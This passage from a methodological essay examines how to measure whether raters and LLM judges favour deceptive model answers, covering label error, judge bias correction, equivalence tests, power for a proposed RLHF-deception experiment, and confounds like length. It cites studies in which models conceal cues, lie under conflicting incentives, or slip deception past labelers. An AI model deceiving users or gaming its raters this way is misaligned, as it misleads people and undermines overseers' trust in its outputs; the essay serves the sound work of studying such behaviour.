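which gives 1.21 side by side, 1.14 for single scoring and 1.33 with the steered alternative. On this model, nano separated the reviews about equally well in all three formats and differed mainly in how often it gave equal scores. The single-scoring figure rests on just two wrong pairs, though, and anything from about 0.9 to 1.5 would be compatible with them.

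Chua and Evans' figures of 63% and 71% exclude ties, so they may overstate how often GPT-4o's ratings would favour concealment. If 40% of the Gemini pairs had tied, and each tie counted as half a win, the concealing reply would win 58% of the time instead of 63%, and the standardised gap would be −0.20 instead of −0.33.

### What labelling errors do to a gap

Labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller, since each group then contains some answers that belong in the other. In the human check by Asad and colleagues, people agreed with 94.4% of GPT-5-Nano's "deceptive" labels and 78.5% of its "non-deceptive" ones. Let H be the true average score of honest answers and L the true average score of deceptive ones. If labelling errors have nothing to do with score, then

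- answers labelled honest average 0.785H + 0.215L
- answers labelled deceptive average 0.056H + 0.944L

and the measured gap is 0.729 × (H − L), or about 73% of the true one. A true gap of 2 points would appear as 1.46. The distance of an AUC from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so a true AUC of 0.80 would appear as 0.72.

The factor also depends on how common deception is. If only one answer in ten were deceptive and GPT-5-Nano made errors at the same rates, 46% of its "deceptive" labels and 98.6% of its "non-deceptive" labels would be right. The measured gap would then be 45% of the true one.

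Labelling errors that correlate with score can instead make a gap look larger. Suppose honest answers average 7, lies that GPT-5-Nano catches average 5, and the 11% of lies that it misses are so polished that they average 8. The true gap is then 1.67 points, but the missed lies raise the average of the answers labelled honest, so the measured gap is 2.10. This pattern is plausible because polish could both fool a judge and raise a quality score.

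*RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed language models, calculates how much mislabelling related to the outcome would reverse the sign of each result. It compares that amount with how often a second judge disagreed with the labels. In one group of conversations with GPT-4o-mini, the second judge classified 82% of the supposed refusals as compliance, but the estimated effect was null with either judge's labels.

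A win rate can also be biased if an LLM judge stands in for people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula

p = π × q1 + (1 − π) × (1 − q0)

where p is the win rate the judge reports and π is the win rate people would give. The judge agrees with people in a share q1 of the pairs where they prefer the named answer and a share q0 of the pairs where they prefer the other one. Suppose people prefer the honest answer in exactly half of the pairs, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. The judge then reports 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%, a preference for honesty that people do not have. If π were 90%, the judge would report 84%, which is too low.

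Solving the formula for π gives (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1), which corrects the 60% back to 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, estimating q1 and q0 from a sample that people have also labelled. The confidence interval must then allow for errors in these estimates too.

### "No significant difference" and equal scores

A result without statistical significance may only mean that the sample was small. Suppose honest answers win 150 of 300 matched pairs. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 50% ± 5.7 points, or about 44% to 56%. A rater that preferred the deceptive answer in 55% of all such pairs could produce this result.

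In the training experiments in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the untrained model lied in 51% of cases, with an interval of 44% to 58%. Rewards meant to favour the business produced no clear increase, although the estimates rose by up to 8 points. If the two rates came from independent samples with equally wide intervals, a rise of 8 points would have an interval of about −2 to +18 points, which includes both no effect and a large one. The researchers limit their null results to the amount of training and reward they tested.

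Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise report that removing expensive labelers from fine-tuning caused no statistically significant increase in deception. However, variance was high at lower true positive rates, so a real increase there would be hard to detect.

An equivalence test can support a claim that two scores are practically equal. The researcher decides in advance which results are close enough to equal, for example any honest win rate between 45% and 55%. The usual version then tests separately whether the data rule out a rate of 45% or less and a rate of 55% or more. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

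With 300 pairs and an observed win rate of exactly 50%, the 90% interval runs from 45.3% to 54.7% and the test just passes. At 51%, it fails. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true rate is 50%, the experiment needs about 860 pairs, or about 5,400 if the bounds are 48% and 52%. These figures assume independent pairs without ties.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence bounds fixed in advance with two checks. The first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The second tests whether the method detects a change known to have an effect. A study of deception could do the same by comparing two sets of honest answers, then comparing honest answers to blatant lies that any competent rater should catch.

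The intervals may be too narrow. The same paper cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the same were true of the 300 pairs, the correct interval would run from about 41% to 59% if the standard error were 40% too small, and from about 36% to 64% if it were 60% too small. One cause of such errors is treating related answers as independent, a problem Miller measured in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Ten answers to one prompt carry less information than ten answers to ten prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument* deals with this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

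### A proposal with four conditions

*Could RLHF accidentally select for deception* is a solo researcher's funding proposal on Manifund. Eight leading chat models would answer 1,000 prompts under four system prompts: one asking for deception, one asking for honesty, a neutral one, and one asking for both honesty and high effort. The last is a control for effort, because a model told to deceive may write with more care. People would complete 2,700 rankings without knowing which system prompt produced each answer, and AI raters would also judge the answers.

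The experiment is still a proposal. Its funding page showed no bids in March 2026, and no results appear to be public as of October 2026. If the researcher raises only part of the $18,000 requested, they would reduce or drop the human rankings first.

The proposal claims an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.1 percentage points from chance. It does not name the test, but the figure matches a one-sided test of whether the deceptive answer comes first in more than 25% of rankings, the share expected if raters chose among four answers at random:

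1. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 2,700) = 0.83 points.
2. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a result 1.645 standard errors above 25%.
3. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.
4. The detectable shift is (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.83 = 2.07 points.

A two-sided test, which would also look for a preference against deception, could detect a shift of 2.3 points.

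Both calculations assume 2,700 independent rankings. But if a prompt produces a strong deceptive answer, everyone who ranks that set of answers will tend to favour it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar rankings for the same prompt are, and is 0 if they are no more alike than rankings for different prompts. With m rankings per prompt, the detectable shift grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × ICC). The proposal doesn't give the number of rankings per prompt, so the table shows three possibilities.

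| Prompts ranked | Rankings per prompt | Detectable shift, ICC 0.1 | Detectable shift, ICC 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 300 | 9 | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 27 | 3.9 points | 6.1 points |

Rankings by the same person are also correlated. If each person completed 20 rankings with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, this alone would raise the smallest detectable shift to 2.9 points.

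Even in the worst case in the table, the experiment could detect a moderate effect. If the other three conditions are equally attractive and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options, a shift of 6.1 points means the deceptive answer beats any one of the others about 57% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a pairwise win rate of 63%, like Gemini's, would put the deceptive answer first in 36% of rankings, 11 points above chance. Clustering would mainly prevent the experiment from detecting small effects.

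The choice of comparison matters more than the sample size. Suppose the deceptive answer comes first in 30% of rankings, the high-effort honest one in 35%, the neutral one in 20% and the plain honest one in 15%. The deceptive answer exceeds the 25% expected by chance, but raters put the high-effort honest answer first more often. The main test should therefore compare those two answers directly.

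Under the proposal, a null result would count as a sign that current training is more robust than the proposal's theory predicts. That conclusion also needs an equivalence test. With independent rankings and no true effect, the experiment would have an 80% chance of showing that the deceptive answer's share is within 2.4 points of 25%. With 27 rankings per prompt and an ICC of 0.3, that margin would widen to 7.2 points.

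### Length, confidence and missing answers

Larger samples do not help if honest and deceptive answers also differ in something else that affects the score. In Chua and Evans' experiment, the concealing reply was shorter in 82% of pairs for Qwen and 69% for Gemini. If GPT-4o chose the shorter reply with probability b regardless of content, the concealing reply would win 0.82b + 0.18(1 − b) of the Qwen pairs. This equals the observed 71% when b is 0.83, and the same calculation for Gemini gives 0.84. A fairly strong preference for shorter replies, almost the same for both models, could produce both overall results without GPT-4o penalizing admissions at all.

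The results for individual cues point the other way. For Gemini with the black-square cue, the concealing reply was shorter in 67% of pairs but won 86% under GPT-4o's ratings. A preference for shorter replies could not by itself raise the win rate above 67%. But the margins are ±33 and ±19 points, so this is weak evidence. Reporting separate win rates for pairs with a shorter concealing reply and pairs with a longer one would be more informative.

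Confidence may be a confound of similar size. Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive answers and asked which one they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of pairs, people chose the answer that the model had reported being able to defend more firmly. This is a standardised difference of 0.77, which is larger than either gap in the cue experiment. However, the study didn't ask people to judge the quality of the answers, and the answers may have differed in more than confidence.

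Missing answers can also shift a result. When Asad and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to answer falsely with maximum certainty, 293 of its 334 MASK replies received a label, and GPT-5-Nano classified 74% of those as deceptive. The method leaves out refusals in ordinary prose, unfinished answers and replies for which the judge's output was unusable. The deception rate would be 65% if the 41 missing replies were all honest and 77% if they were all deceptive. Leaving out refusals can also distort a score gap. If a model refuses to tell the most harmful lies, the remaining deceptive answers are milder, so a rater has less reason to mark them down.

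Keeping only certain pairs can distort a gap in the same way. Chua and Evans' results, for instance, apply only to questions on which a model sometimes acknowledged the cue and sometimes did not. A flaw in the setup can also reverse a conclusion. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing passages in the reading experiment, they found that training raised accuracy.

### Small groups, few runs and many comparisons

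The margins in the cue experiment also show that some results rest on very few pairs. For DeepSeek and the wrong-example cue, the reported 80% ± 39 matches four wins in five pairs. For Qwen and the same cue, the paper reports 100% ± 0, but the result is still uncertain. The standard formula for the margin contains p × (1 − p), where p is the win rate, so the margin is zero whenever one side wins every pair. If there were ten such pairs, an exact calculation would give an interval from 69% to 100%. Asad and colleagues avoided this problem in their human comparison by using an exact method.

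Training experiments have a further source of error, because two runs with the same settings but different random choices can produce different policies. Testing one policy on thousands of prompts measures that policy precisely but gives little information about the next run. Suppose three runs produce policies that lie in 10%, 14% and 24% of their answers. The average is 16%, but the 95% interval for the average over all such runs is from below zero to 34%. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their 405-billion-parameter model only once or a few times, so its figure of 14% undetected deception is less certain than the number of test prompts suggests.

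Results from one judge may not carry over to others either. The first version of the JUSSA paper tested the poems only with nano, so it could not show that the steered alternative makes the full GPT-4.1 worse. Testing more poems would have made the estimate for nano more precise, but finding this difference required testing other judges.

When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The first version of the JUSSA paper compared replies for 13 kinds of manipulation on three measures with two judges. That makes 78 comparisons, each based on 40 questions. If no real differences existed, about four of the 78 would still pass a test at the 5% level.

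Holm's method guards against this by testing the smallest p-value against 0.05 / 78, the next against 0.05 / 77, and so on until one fails. Without ties, a judge would need to rank 27 of 40 pairs correctly (67.5%) to do significantly better than chance in a single test, and 32 (80%) to pass Holm's first step. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 70% for risk distortion would pass the single test but not Holm's first step, while its 87.5% for cherry-picked evidence would easily pass both. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant.

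*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every comparison instead of only the ones a user chooses to report. It also calculates standard errors for related answers and the number of test items needed to detect a given difference.

### What a convincing study would report

- Counts of wins, ties and losses for matched pairs, with the standard deviation of the score differences and the correlation within pairs.
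- The error rates of the deception labels, checked by people separately for high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
- Honest answers written with as much effort as the deceptive ones, and results split by which answer is longer.
- The number of refusals, unusable answers and excluded pairs, and how far they could change the result.
- Intervals that account for repeated prompts and raters, with equivalence bounds set before data collection.
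- Separate results for several raters and, in training experiments, several runs.
- One main comparison chosen in advance, and a correction that covers all the others.
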